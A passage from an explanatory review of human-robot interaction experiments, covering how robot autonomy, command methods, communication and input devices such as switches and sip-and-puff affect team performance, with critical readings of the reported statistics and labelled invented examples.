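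This finding reflects how people behave as much as what robots could do in 2007. A better robot would get stuck less often, but its operator would have even less reason to watch it. Bahodi later ran an experiment with the same two-by-two structure, varying the number of robots and the presence of warnings. People were more likely to look at alerts when the interface displayed them explicitly, and the difficulty of the task affected how willing they were to let the robots act alone. However, Goodrich and colleagues point out that false alarms can make warnings much less effective.

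### Plays, waypoints or a free choice

Zone defence took a lot of clicking because the robots had no command for it. A play is a single command that starts several robots on a coordinated plan. The idea comes from team sports, where a coach can call a play by name and leave the details to the players. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller argues that a supervisor should be free to give such loose orders or much more detailed ones, as human managers do. In a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft, an operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or specify the plan in detail, down to the formation in which the aircraft approached.

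Miller adds that the supervisor must know what the subordinate can and cannot do, and must give more explicit instructions when in doubt. Being free to choose commands is therefore useful only to a supervisor who can tell when a play is likely to fail.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple version of this interface in a game called RoboFlag. A person directed up to eight simulated robots that tried to capture an opponent's flag, and the opponent had the same number of robots. The person could command the robots through plays, through waypoints, or through both. The paper describes three experiments:

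- In the first, the opponent's behaviour was unpredictably offensive or defensive. The delegation interface increased the rate of successful missions and shortened the time they took.
- The second compared the restricted interfaces with a free choice. People performed better when they could use both plays and waypoints, though they reported a slightly higher workload.
- The third tested eight interfaces, which varied in how abstract the commands were and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

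People with a free choice have every option that the restricted interfaces offer, so they can do worse only because choosing takes effort or because they choose badly. The small rise in workload suggests that choosing does take effort, but with four robots the benefit outweighed it. With eight, people may not have had time to give individual robots the detailed instructions that made the choice valuable. But a team of eight also faced eight opponents, which made the game more complicated, so the result does not show that the number of robots under command removed the benefit.

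Parasuraman and colleagues also built a computer model of the operator's tasks and ran it many times with random variations. Its results closely matched the changes in workload that people reported with the different interfaces. This supports their account of why workload changed, but it does not explain performance. Two years later, Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a US company, described the experimental research on people supervising unmanned vehicles as a small body of work.

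### A team command in a tagging game

People who have a team command do not necessarily use it. In the second of their new experiments, Goodrich and colleagues gave each of 11 people a team of three robots and asked them to tag three opponents that wandered through a maze. To tag an opponent, two of the three robots had to be close to it at the same time. At random intervals, a game of Tetris replaced the robots on the screen, and the person could not watch or direct them until the game ended.

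There were five configurations. The main differences were in the commands available and in what the robots did without being told.

| Configuration | Main commands | Unprompted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teleoperation | None |
| 2 | Wander or follow an opponent | Free themselves if stuck while following |
| 3 | Wander or follow | Wander when idle, follow opponents they meet, free themselves if stuck |
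| 4 | Wander, follow or move the whole team | Wait when idle; follow opponents they meet while wandering, free themselves if stuck |
| 5 | Wander, follow or move the whole team | Same as configuration 3 |

Configurations 3 and 5 most often had at least one robot within sonar range of an opponent, followed by 2 and 4, with teleoperation last. Having one robot in range was not enough to win the game, since a single robot cannot make a tag, but the more autonomous configurations also tended to finish the game sooner.

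Each configuration led people to play differently. With teleoperation, they spread the robots out and tried to drive an opponent towards a teammate. In configuration 2, they set all the robots wandering and ordered one to follow when it came near an opponent. In configuration 3, they waited until a robot began to follow by itself, then guided another to help it.

Configuration 4 added the command to move the whole team, but very few people used it. The command worked while people were attending to the robots but worked badly during Tetris, because the robots stopped on arrival and waited for instructions. In configuration 5, the robots began to wander or follow after the move, and more people used the command. Configuration 5 produced fewer contacts than configuration 3 while people were at the controls, but many more while they were away. People seem to have spent their time at the controls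 setting up plans that would continue without them.

Configuration 5 is therefore a practical example of autonomy that fits the method of control, because the same command was more useful when the robots could do something sensible after carrying it out. The evidence comes from only 11 people, and the account of their strategies is based on observing how they played. The experiment is also relevant to variable autonomy, since the robots in several configurations could switch behaviour during a game.

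### Controlling paths or controlling costs

More detailed control can make a plan worse even when the software is good at planning. In their last experiment, Goodrich and colleagues gave 30 people a mission in which three robots had to reach three different places, either at the same time or in a set order. The robots started from separate positions, could not stop on the way, and had to cross dangerous ground. Planning software found the possible paths and arrival times for each robot and scored each option by how much danger the robot would face and for how long. Each person had to choose a combination that met the timing requirements with the lowest total score.

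The planner was the same throughout, but people used four different displays:

- a graph of each robot's cost against its arrival time, on which they could try different times;
- a map of the dangerous areas and the paths, on which they could change the path of one robot while the others adjusted to keep the timing right;
- a plain set of possible arrival times;
- bars showing each robot's cost and the team's total, which they could drag up or down.

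Each participant used all four displays at two levels of maze complexity and under three sets of rules, for a total of 24 combinations. One set of rules added no restriction, one forbade some areas, and one required minimum cost for certain robots.

People rated their workload significantly higher on the NASA-TLX with the map than with the other displays, and they clicked more. The map also led to significantly more costly plans, even after the researchers allowed for the maze's complexity and the path restrictions. Its one advantage was that people responded faster when some areas were forbidden, presumably because a rule about places is easier to follow on a map. Without such a rule, response times did not differ significantly between displays.

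The comparison with the plain set of times helps to explain why the map did poorly even though it gave people the most information about where the robots would go. The planner had already chosen the best path for each arrival time. People who chose only times kept those paths, while people who changed individual paths could replace them with worse ones.

Total cost is not always the right measure of a plan, though. Goodrich and colleagues note that an operator may accept a higher total because one robot is disposable or one target matters less. The experiment scored people on total cost, which favours displays that leave most decisions to the planner. Someone who knew that a road had just flooded would probably want the map.

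### Two operators and 24 robots

The most detailed comparison of manual and automated route planning is *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, a 2010 conference paper from the University of Pittsburgh by Wang, Lewis and Chien. In the experiment, 30 teams of two people searched a simulated office building for casualties, with each team controlling 24 simulated robots. None of the participants had controlled a robot before. The teams trained for 30 minutes and then searched for 25 minutes.

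Fifteen teams directed the robots with waypoints, while in the other 15 the robots planned their own routes. Each of these robots looked for places that would add most to the shared map and sent its destination to some nearby robots so that they could search elsewhere. People in these teams were to steer a robot only if it became stuck. Both groups used the same screen, with small video images from all the robots, a larger image from the selected robot, and a map on which they marked casualties.

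| Average per team | Manual waypoints | Automated planning |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties found | 12.33 | 15.86 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 638.89 | 729.69 |
| Error in marked positions | 0.670 | 0.521 |
| Casualties that left a camera's view unmarked | 43.07 | 69.71 |
| Seconds from selecting a robot to marking a casualty | 18.58 | 31.35 |

The teams with automated planning found about 29 percent more casualties and marked their positions more accurately. This seems to be mainly because their robots kept moving. In the manual teams, an average of three or four robots never received a waypoint, and another six to eight stopped after completing a single set. Two people could not keep 24 robots supplied with routes. With four robots, manual teams might have done just as well.

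Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in casualties per square metre and conclude that the gain came exclusively from the larger area. The averages don't fully support this conclusion. The area grew by only 14 percent, so the teams with automated planning also found somewhat more casualties per square metre. Fifteen teams per group may have been too few to show whether that difference was real.

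The last two rows of the table suggest that automated planning had a drawback. People using it took 13 seconds longer to mark a casualty after selecting a robot, and many more casualties passed across their screens unmarked. The researchers take this as a sign of poorer situation awareness, masked by the advantage of having robots that never stopped moving. But constantly moving robots also bring more casualties into view. If each casualty found counts as one sighting, the automated teams marked about 19 percent of sightings and the manual teams about 22 percent, a much smaller gap than the raw counts suggest. The delay in marking is stronger evidence of poorer awareness, although people may have spent some of that time stopping a moving robot and finding it on the map.

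In an earlier experiment by the same group, each participant monitored 12 robots that replayed routes recorded from previous participants. Those monitoring found twice as many casualties as people who also had to navigate, and reported a much lower workload. Since people had produced the routes, planning software could not explain the gain. Not having to navigate was enough to produce it, so the finding is more likely to hold for newer robots.

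Automation may also have affected how people worked together. Of the 15 automated teams, eight shared control of all the robots, three divided the robots between them, and four mixed the two approaches. Among the manual teams, three shared, nine divided and three mixed. Teams that shared control found more casualties than teams that divided the robots, but 8 of the 11 sharing teams had automated planning, against 3 of the 12 dividing teams, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of sharing from that of automation. In an analysis that included both factors, casualties found per area explored still differed between strategies. But the teams chose their own strategies, so pairs who got on well may have been more likely to share.

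### Autonomy and control changed together

When a designer replaces a joystick with waypoints, the person gives a different command and the robot does more by itself. Most of the experiments above change both the control method and the level of autonomy at once. They can rank the combinations, which may be enough for someone choosing between two finished systems. The ranking is less useful to an engineer who has one of the systems and must choose whether to improve the robot or the controls. Showing that autonomy and the control method have to fit each other requires the four-way comparison described in the first section.

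| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick, junctions and waypoints | Command and unprompted behaviour | Task and type of robot |
| Stopped robots | Driving scheme and alarm, in all four combinations | Task and robot |
| Tagging game, configurations 3 and 5 | Team command | Individual robots' unprompted behaviour |
| Tagging game, configurations 4 and 5 | What idle robots did | Available commands |
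| Timed mission | Display and commands | Route planner |
| RoboFlag, third experiment | Available commands and number of robots | Type of game |
| Pittsburgh teams | Who planned the routes, and so the commands | Display, building and number of robots |

The stopped-robot experiment comes closest. It has all four conditions, waypoints and teleoperation each with and without the alarm, and the value of the alarm appears to depend on how the person drives the robot. It still doesn't isolate autonomy, because waypoints differ from teleoperation in the command as well as in what the robot does. It tests whether a particular kind of feedback suits one driving scheme more than another. Goodrich and colleagues also report a significant difference between the driving schemes without the alarm and none with it, but the test would have to compare those two differences directly, because one can be significant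 and the other fall just short even when they are nearly equal.

In the tagging game, configurations 3, 4 and 5 fill three cells of a two-by-two table that crosses the team command with automatic wandering. The missing configuration would have neither, but its robots could still follow opponents and free themselves. Configuration 2 is similar but lacks most of those abilities, so it cannot fill the fourth cell. Without that cell, it is impossible to calculate whether automatic wandering helped the team command more than it helped the ordinary commands.

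The timed mission holds the planner constant, so it provides good evidence that the method of control matters. Testing whether the best controls depend on the robots' abilities would require a second, weaker planner. They would depend on those abilities if, for example, the map display led to better plans with the weaker planner but worse plans with the stronger one. The Pittsburgh study can't test this either, because it varies the planning but uses only one display.

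Measuring autonomy and control separately is not enough. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) distinguish the efficiency of interaction, or how well a person can understand and instruct a robot, from the efficiency of neglect, or how well the robot performs alone. They stress that a failure in one often causes a failure in the other. For example, a vague instruction can send a capable robot to the wrong room, making it seem to perform poorly on its own.

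The maze study could have separated some of these effects by adding two conditions. Part of the waypoint robot's advantage after 30 seconds may be that it still had instructions left, while a junction robot held only one at a time. To test this, some students could have queued several junction commands ("left, then left, then right"), and others could have given one waypoint at a time. If queued junction commands lasted as long as queued waypoints, a designer could keep the joystick-like simplicity of "turn left" and add only a short memory to the robot.

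## Experiments that raise autonomy with and without better communication

An operator who chooses every room for a search robot knows which room it is searching because she sent it there. If the robot chooses the rooms itself, she has less to do, but she needs another way to know where it is.

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish burden, the work of managing the robot, from opacity, the difficulty of following what it does. They expected burden to fall and opacity to rise as autonomy increased, until the problems caused by opacity offset the effort saved. Team performance would therefore peak somewhere below full autonomy.

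The argument applies to people and robots that depend on each other's work. For example, a firefighter and a robot searching the same floor may both search one room or block each other in a doorway. By contrast, nobody needs to know where a robot is while it cleans an empty office. The invented figures below show how many seconds the firefighter and robot might lose per room.

| What the robot decides | Giving commands | Clashes without updates | Clashes with updates | Total without updates | Total with updates |
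|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 5 | 5 | 65 | 65 |
| How to get into a room | 35 | 10 | 6 | 45 | 41 |
| Which room to search | 15 | 15 | 8 | 30 | 23 |
| Everything | 2 | 45 | 10 | 47 | 12 |

Without updates, the last step up in autonomy saves 13 seconds of giving commands but adds 30 seconds of clashes, so the team does best one level below the top. If the firefighter and the robot keep each other informed, the same step adds only 2 seconds of clashes, and the team does best at full autonomy. The alarm in the stopped-robot experiment made a similar difference. Testing the whole argument would require an experiment that varies both autonomy and communication.

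### Blocks World for Teams

Johnson and colleagues varied autonomy alone. In their computer game, Blocks World for Teams, a person and a software partner each moved a figure around nine rooms, looking for coloured blocks to deliver in a set order. Neither could see the other, and each saw only the blocks in the room it was in. The person also instructed the partner, at one of four levels.

| Level | Commands | What the partner decided |
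|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3| Find a colour or deliver a colour | Which room to search |
| 4 | Achieve the goal | Which room to search, which colour to look for and when to deliver it |

The researchers wanted to rule out two other explanations for poor teamwork. To keep people from trusting the partner too much, they programmed it never to make a mistake or forget what it had seen. It searched the nearest unsearched room, as most human players did, so that people would find it predictable. To keep people from using it too little, they offered only the highest kind of command available at each level. The partner reported only the completion of its tasks.

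Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology practised until they were proficient, then played at all four levels. They ranked the levels by how demanding the partner was and by how aware they were of its current and future actions. Both burden and awareness fell clearly as autonomy rose. On the test that Johnson and colleagues used for rankings, burden scored 34.225 and awareness 49.700, both above the significance threshold of 7.815. The number of commands people gave also fell.

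The partner spent much less time idle at the higher levels, but this produced no clear gain in speed. Every game ended when the sequence was complete, so the number of blocks delivered was bound to be similar, but the number of rooms entered hardly changed either. Fan-out measured by counting active robots would still have been high at the fourth level.

Coordination was worst at level 4. The partner blocked the person from entering a room far more often than at any other level. The two also spent time holding blocks of the same colour, which was wasted effort because the sequence never repeated a colour. Players lost ten blocks during the experiment by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them out of order. Five were lost at level 4 and three at level 1. Johnson and colleagues blame opacity for the losses at level 4 and the effort of giving so many commands for those at level 1.

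Sixty-three percent of participants said the level 3 team had performed best, and 17 percent chose level 4. Participants also significantly preferred to play with the level 3 partner again. Some said it was predictable, and one described it as "automatic, but still have control".

### How much of the claim survives

As predicted, average completion time fell and then rose as autonomy increased. But the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Differences at least this large would turn up in about one experiment in five even if the level of autonomy had no effect. Johnson and colleagues point out that times varied by about 160 seconds from game to game, while a typical error, such as searching for a block that the partner already had, added perhaps 30 seconds. The experiment may have been too small to detect a real slowdown, if there was one.

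They add that level 4 was not the fastest for 83 percent of participants, or 20 out of 24. If the four levels made no difference, the expected number would be 18, and 20 or more would occur about a quarter of the time.

The lost blocks are weak evidence too. If each loss were equally likely at every level, there would still be about an 8 percent chance that at least five of the ten happened at level 4. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the losses as independent, and one careless player may have lost several.

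The time spent holding the same colour is harder to dismiss, but it is partly a result of the rules. The partner could choose a colour for itself only at level 4, so only at that level could its choice duplicate the person's. The best behavioural evidence is the blocked doorways, which were significantly more common at level 4, although waiting at a door is sometimes the quickest thing to do.

These clashes also had more than one possible cause. The partner did not know what the person was carrying or which rooms the person had searched, so it could duplicate work even if a better display helped the person understand the partner perfectly. People at level 4 also had only the highest-level command, so besides not knowing what the partner was doing, they could no longer redirect it. They may have preferred level 3 partly because it gave them more control.

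Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out all communication except completion reports, and argue that many real systems are just as opaque. The experiment is therefore a fair test of autonomy without further communication, but it cannot show how much more communication would have helped, because no team had it.

*RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a second study that gives some idea of what was missing. Twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60 percent of their messages reported where blocks were or how the work was going. When the order of the blocks imposed few constraints, players mostly shared locations and assigned tasks. When the order became more complicated, they mainly reported progress. The players clearly thought this information was worth sharing, although the study did not compare them with teams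 that had to do without it. The same group based a design method, coactive design, on the need for such exchanges and later used it in a robotics competition.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the original one. As a partner's autonomy rises, it can become easier to command but harder to work with, even if it never makes mistakes, and people may prefer a partner that leaves the overall plan to them. The experiment did not establish that full autonomy made teams slower. Its partner made no mistakes, so the result doesn't depend on the failings of 2012 software, but a partner that could see the person's blocks would probably have caused fewer clashes.

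### A robot that argues for its route

Giving a robot more say in the plan can improve a team's performance if the robot can also discuss the plan. *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making* (Azhar and Sklar, 2016) asked 60 people to search for treasure with a robot that had limited energy. The robot moved around an arena that the person could not see and sent back pictures. The team had to decide which rooms to visit, in what order, and whether the pictures showed treasure.

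Each person played with two robots, Mary and Fiona. With Mary, the person made all three decisions and the robot obeyed. With Fiona, the person and the robot each made a plan, and the software compared them. If the plans differed, the robot proposed its own and the person could agree, disagree or ask why. In one game, a player wanted to visit rooms 3, 4, 6 and 5 in that order. The robot proposed 4, 5, 6 and 3. When the player asked why, the robot explained that this route had a lower cost, and the player accepted it. If the player had refused, the robot would have followed the player's plan.

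The conversation took place through menus, not free speech. Half of the participants played with Fiona first. Twenty-seven people played with physical robots and 33 with simulated ones.

| Measure | With discussion | F value |
|---|---|---|
| Planning time before the robot moved | Longer | 55.33 |
| Time from first movement to the end | Shorter | 24.25 |
| Distance travelled | Shorter | 27.32 |
| Game score | Higher | 15.02 |

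An F value compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them, and here any value above 6.86 was significant at the 1 percent level. A higher F value means clearer evidence of a difference, but not necessarily a larger one. The second row excludes the discussion, so it does not show that the whole game was quicker. Participants reported no significant increase in mental demand or communication effort, which surprised the researchers, who had expected disagreement to be tiring.

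People also trusted Fiona more (F = 52.50), but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because the analysis treated 360 answers from 60 people as independent.

The main difficulty is that Fiona planned routes as well as discussing them. Both robots could navigate between rooms, but only Fiona worked out a good order for visiting them. A person planning for Mary had a map without distances. The shorter routes may therefore have come from the route planner, and the discussion may have added little. A third robot that displayed its preferred route without discussing it would have separated the effects of planning and discussion. Another useful comparison would give Mary's supervisor the planner's distances.

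The study also does not directly contradict the Blocks World result. Neither robot could choose the rooms without the person's agreement, so even Fiona was well below full autonomy. Azhar and Sklar found that a robot that took part in planning had an advantage over one that only obeyed, and Johnson and colleagues would also have expected an advantage at these levels of autonomy.

### A robot that shows its next step

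Narayanan, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Planning for Peer-to-peer Teaming and its Evaluation in Remote Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a robot that could continue without an answer. Nineteen volunteers each worked with a simulated humanoid robot in an office building after a disaster. They had 20 minutes to report the number of casualties in as many rooms as possible while solving three-dimensional puzzles. After one minute, they learned which doors might be blocked. The robot did not have this information and could detect a blocked door only by pushing it.

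Both versions of the robot displayed a list of the actions it could perform next. One version waited for the person to choose. The other, which the researchers call a peer, had a planner and highlighted the action it intended to take. If the person did not respond within 10 seconds, it performed that action.

Teams with the planning robot covered more rooms and did better on the puzzles. *Plan or not* (2014), a longer account of the study, gives a fan-out of 2.30 for the planning robot and 1.66 for the other. By the formula introduced earlier, the planning robot would take up about 43 percent of a person's time and the other about 60 percent. People nevertheless rated their workload almost the same with both robots. They may have spent their spare time on the puzzles or, as the researchers suggest, preferred to rely on themselves at first. They increasingly let the robot act on its own for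 most of the session, but intervened more again as time ran out.

The researchers also ran the planning robot three times without a person. Teams with the waiting robot did no better on room coverage than the planning robot did alone, while teams with the planning robot did better than either. The waiting robot is a good example of commands that are too detailed, since people had to approve its every movement and also had puzzles to solve. The result is weaker evidence about supervision in general. *Plan or not* acknowledges that the supervised robot's automation was limited, and proposes a fairer comparison in which people could give it larger goals.

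Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the planning robot did not reduce situation awareness, perhaps because the highlighted action showed people what would happen next. However, *Plan or not* reports an F value of 3.50 with a p-value of 0.67, and for a study of this size, that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. A nearly significant difference with only 19 people is weak evidence that there was no difference. The study also did not test a planning robot that kept its intentions hidden, so it is impossible to say how much the highlighting contributed.

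### A partner that announces what it is doing

A later experiment used more levels of autonomy and a partner that sometimes made mistakes. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), 50 people played an office game with a software agent drawn as a robot. Together they sorted books, filed documents and accepted deliveries. Only the person could pick up documents, and only the agent could pick up their labels, so neither could finish alone.

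Each of the five conditions had ten players, who played three eight-minute games. With no autonomy, the agent only followed commands. At the low level, when a problem arose, it also asked what to do. At the moderate level, it suggested an action and waited for approval. At the high level, it acted and told the person that it had switched. In the fifth condition, the agent changed its level of autonomy according to the situation.

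| Agent's autonomy | Average score | Commands per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 30 |
| Low | 197.4 | 31 |
| Moderate | 203.3 | 19 |
| High | 210.9 | 16 |
| Changing | 220 | 17.5 |

None of the differences in score was significant. Among the fixed levels of autonomy, the highest had the best average score, so the average did not peak below full autonomy. But its lead over no autonomy was only about 5 points, and scores typically varied by more than 30. Teams did accept significantly more deliveries in the high and changing autonomy conditions, because the agent answered the doorbell without waiting for a command.

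At the low autonomy level, the agent asked 2,181 questions, and people responded to only 27 percent of them. Some said they missed the messages because they were busy with their own work. Others disliked moving from the keyboard to the mouse to answer. A robot that asks for instructions is easy to understand, but each question adds to the burden that its autonomy was meant to reduce, and takes more of the person's time than being told about a decision would.

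People were also annoyed when the agent suggested that they change their own plans, even if the suggestion was sensible. When it brought a label of the wrong colour at the high level, they usually corrected it or found a use for the label. These repairs kept the scores close together and may have hidden some of the harm from the agent's mistakes. They would be harder to make in a burning building than in an office game.

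### When the automation fails

The partner in Blocks World was never wrong, so that experiment could not show what happens when a robot fails and a person has to take over. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to examine this problem for automation in general. It ranked systems by degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it takes on later stages of a task, such as making decisions instead of only collecting information, or if it does more of the work within a stage.

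On average, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed. After a failure, the person must first find out what has happened, as an operator must when returning to a neglected robot.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often failures occur and how much they matter. Suppose that a team scores 95 with a highly automated robot on a routine mission and 40 when the robot fails. With a less automated robot it scores 85 and 70. (These figures are invented.) If a fraction p of missions includes a failure, the average scores are equal when

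95 − 55p = 85 − 15p,

which gives p = 0.25. Below that rate, the highly automated robot has the better average. But if a failure could kill someone, a designer would give it far more weight than these scores do, and might choose the other robot even if failures were rare.

Researchers disagree about whether such averages can guide the design of a particular system. The engineer David Kaber objected that individual experiments on levels of automation show inconsistent trends. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied automation in realistic control rooms, go further and doubt that such data can be used to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and their behaviour emerges from how their parts work together. They would rather draw design principles from observations of complex work than deduce them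 from a general model.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the model, arguing that simplifications and refinements can answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a tendency across 18 experiments can be real and still be a poor guide to one control room, where trained crews, procedures and alarms may all help people recover. But if the effect regularly disappeared in such settings, the model would be of little use for the systems where failures matter most. Robot researchers can sensibly treat Onnasch and colleagues' result as a reason to test what happens when the robot fails, as well as how it performs when everything works. Neither Azhar and Sklar nor Narayanan and colleagues included such a test, though the robot in Narayanan's study could at least encounter blocked doors.

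### When the task becomes more complicated

The best level of autonomy for a given robot and operator may also change with the task. Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, asked 20 people to visit a model home through a wheeled robot with a camera and a screen. At the lower level, they steered by pointing at the video image, and the robot slowed down near obstacles. At the higher level, they clicked on a map or on the name of a room and the robot drove there, but they could switch to steering at any time.

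In the simple task, participants had to find the resident, played by a humanoid robot, exchange a few words and return to the charger. The complicated task was an inspection for things such as an open front door, a running tap and objects on the floor that could cause a fall.

| Average rating, out of 5 | Steering | Autonomous driving |
|---|---|---|
| Own performance, simple task | 3.74 | 4.32 |
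| Own performance, complicated task | 4.50 | 4.16 |
| Frustration, simple task | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| Frustration, complicated task | 1.75 | 2.32 |

People thought they did better with autonomous driving in the simple task and with steering in the complicated one. The earlier measure of fit is (4.32 − 3.74) − (4.16 − 4.50) = 0.92 points here, and the reversal was statistically significant. Frustration followed the same pattern.

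People's performance, unlike their confidence, differed little between steering and autonomous driving. In the simple task, 19 people completed everything with steering and 17 with autonomous driving. In the complicated task, the numbers were 10 and 11. Eight people using steering and nine using autonomous driving noticed the object that could cause a fall. The completion figures are hard to interpret because the researchers counted a session as steering if the person had steered for more than half of the tasks, even if it began as autonomous driving. Olatunji and colleagues also report a significant reversal for mental demand, but their F value of 1.589 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.21, not the 0.009 in their text. The study is therefore evidence that people's confidence in a level of autonomy depends on the task, but not that their results do.

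The reversal in the ratings makes sense if the tasks needed different commands. Clicking on the map is a convenient way to send the robot across a flat, but it is less suitable for looking behind a table, because the robot takes the most direct route and may stop facing the wrong way. Some of the frustration also came from the robot's laser scanner, which could detect obstacles at only one height, so the robot sometimes hit furniture while driving autonomously. A newer robot might avoid the table, but a click on the map would still not specify what the caregiver wanted to look at.

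Twelve of the 20 people switched from autonomous driving to steering the robot themselves, nine of them in the complicated task. Some switched because they could not tell what the robot was doing, the problem Johnson and colleagues had predicted. Others switched because the robot was stuck, because they had given it the wrong instruction or because they wanted to adjust its position. A clearer display might have kept the first group from taking over, but people who wanted the robot to turn slightly left would still have needed a way to tell it to.

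## Experiments that vary the input device or the kind of command

With a joystick, a small hand movement can turn a robot slightly to the left, but many people who rely on robotic wheelchairs and arms cannot make that movement reliably. Some use a head array, which is a headrest with switches in it, or sip-and-puff, which converts breaths in and out of a tube into commands. People with almost no voluntary movement may need a brain-computer interface, which converts patterns of electrical activity in the brain into commands. Argall notes in *Interface-Aware Intelligence for Robot Teleoperation and Autonomy* that a joystick, a head array and sip-and-puff differ in how people activate them, how many dimensions of movement they cover, and whether a stronger input produces a stronger response.

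Researchers can swap one of these devices for another without changing the robot, so the devices are useful for testing whether the method of control has to match the robot's level of autonomy.

### How slow input limits steering

Steering is a series of corrections, and each must arrive before the robot has drifted too far. In an invented example, a wheelchair approaches a doorway with 10 centimetres to spare on each side, and its heading is 10 degrees off. Until the next correction, it drifts sideways by

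speed × time × sin 10°.

| Device (invented times) | Time between corrections | Drift at 1 metre per second | Top speed for a drift of 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | 0.25 s | 4 cm | 2.3 m/s |
| Four-option switch | 1 s | 17 cm | 0.58 m/s |
| The same switch, with one choice misread | 2 s | 35 cm | 0.29 m/s |

The driver can go through at 1 metre per second with the joystick, but with the switch she has to slow down by almost half, and by more than two-thirds to allow for one misread choice. If the switch offers only sharp turns, each correction may also need another to undo it. Alternative devices also slow people down in practice. In *Wheelchair Control with Inductive Intra Oral Tongue Interface for Individuals with Tetraplegia*, participants who drove with their tongues reached top average speeds of 0.42 to 0.74 metres per second, or 41 to 71 percent of their speed with a joystick.

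The same switch is much better suited to choosing a destination. Three successive choices among four options can pick out any of 64 rooms. *A novel shared position control method for robot navigation* (Sinyukov and Padır, 2018) used a map of 500 by 370 cells, each 10 centimetres across. Nine choices can identify any of its 185,000 cells, because 4⁹ is 262,144. At one choice a second, that takes nine seconds, however far away the destination is. Steering a chair for 30 metres at 1 metre per second would take about 30 choices, and each would have to be made on time.

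Errors increase the number of choices. If the device reads 80 percent of them correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three options, each choice carries

log₂ 4 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ (0.2 / 3) ≈ 0.96 bits

of information, instead of 2. Identifying one cell then takes about 18 choices on average. But a misread choice on a map costs only a little time, since later choices can correct it, while a misread choice in a doorway may cause a collision.

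Sinyukov and Padır's method lets the wheelchair start moving before the driver has finished specifying her destination. The screen shows a map divided into four coloured areas, and the driver picks the colour that covers her destination. The software raises the probability of the places in that area and lowers the others, allowing for the input device's error rate. It then sends the chair towards the reachable point with the shortest expected remaining journey. It redraws the areas so that they are about equally probable, and the driver chooses again. If choosing takes 18 seconds and driving takes 30, a chair that moves only after the destination is fully specified needs 48 seconds, and overlapping the two could save up to 18 seconds.

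The method was tested in simulation and on a real robotic wheelchair. The simulated device could misread the driver's choice, but the simulated driver always picked the right colour, so the simulation cannot show whether a person could find her destination on a map that is recoloured every second. The method also needs an accurate map and a fixed destination, so it cannot be used to follow a friend through a shop.

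The slower or noisier the input device, the more of the steering the robot must do by itself, and a robot that cannot avoid a door frame needs a driver with a fast device. This reason to match autonomy to the method of control comes from the limit on input, so it applies to robots of any period.

### Blending the person's command with the robot's

Choosing a destination takes the steering away from the driver, and she may not want that. Argall (2016) argues that users' acceptance, rather than measured performance, has the final word on how an assistive device shares control. Many shared-control systems keep the person steering and combine her input with the robot's:

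command = (1 − a) × human input + a × robot input.

When a is 0, the person has full control, and when it is 1, the robot does. Suppose that a is 0.7 and that the driver should turn right at 10 degrees per second to line up with a doorway. Her switch offers only 30 degrees per second or nothing. She chooses 30, the robot calculates 10, and the chair turns at

0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 degrees per second.

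After one second, the chair has turned 6 degrees too far, instead of 20.

Now suppose that she wants to turn right towards a lift, but the robot guesses that she is heading for a doorway on the left. It plans a left turn of 20 degrees per second. Counting left turns as negative, the result is

0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 20 = −5 degrees per second.

The chair turns slowly left while she signals right. Even with a joystick that allowed 45 degrees per second, she could not overrule the robot, because pushing it all the way over would give −0.5. Her original command would turn the chair right only if a were below 0.6. Slow and coarse devices make this problem worse, because their users need the most help but give the robot the least information about where they want to go.

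Blending can fail even when the robot has guessed the destination correctly. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues pointed out in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces* (2017) that blending does not guarantee safety. For example, if the driver steers left of a pillar and the robot steers right of it, the average of the two safe commands may send the wheelchair straight into the pillar.

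Much therefore depends on how the software sets a. In the blending method Ezeh and colleagues tested, the robot's share of control grows as the wheelchair gets closer to an obstacle. Urdiales instead weights the person and the robot by how efficiently each is driving at that moment, and tried this with volunteers with various disabilities at a hospital in Rome. A skilled driver would then keep most of the control, though her efficiency may fall in tight spaces for reasons unrelated to skill.

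The software can also hold back its help until it is fairly sure of the goal. In 2012, Carlson and Demiris, in *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair*, described a joystick-driven chair that calculates its confidence in each doorway:

confidence = e^(−d) × e^(−2θ/π).

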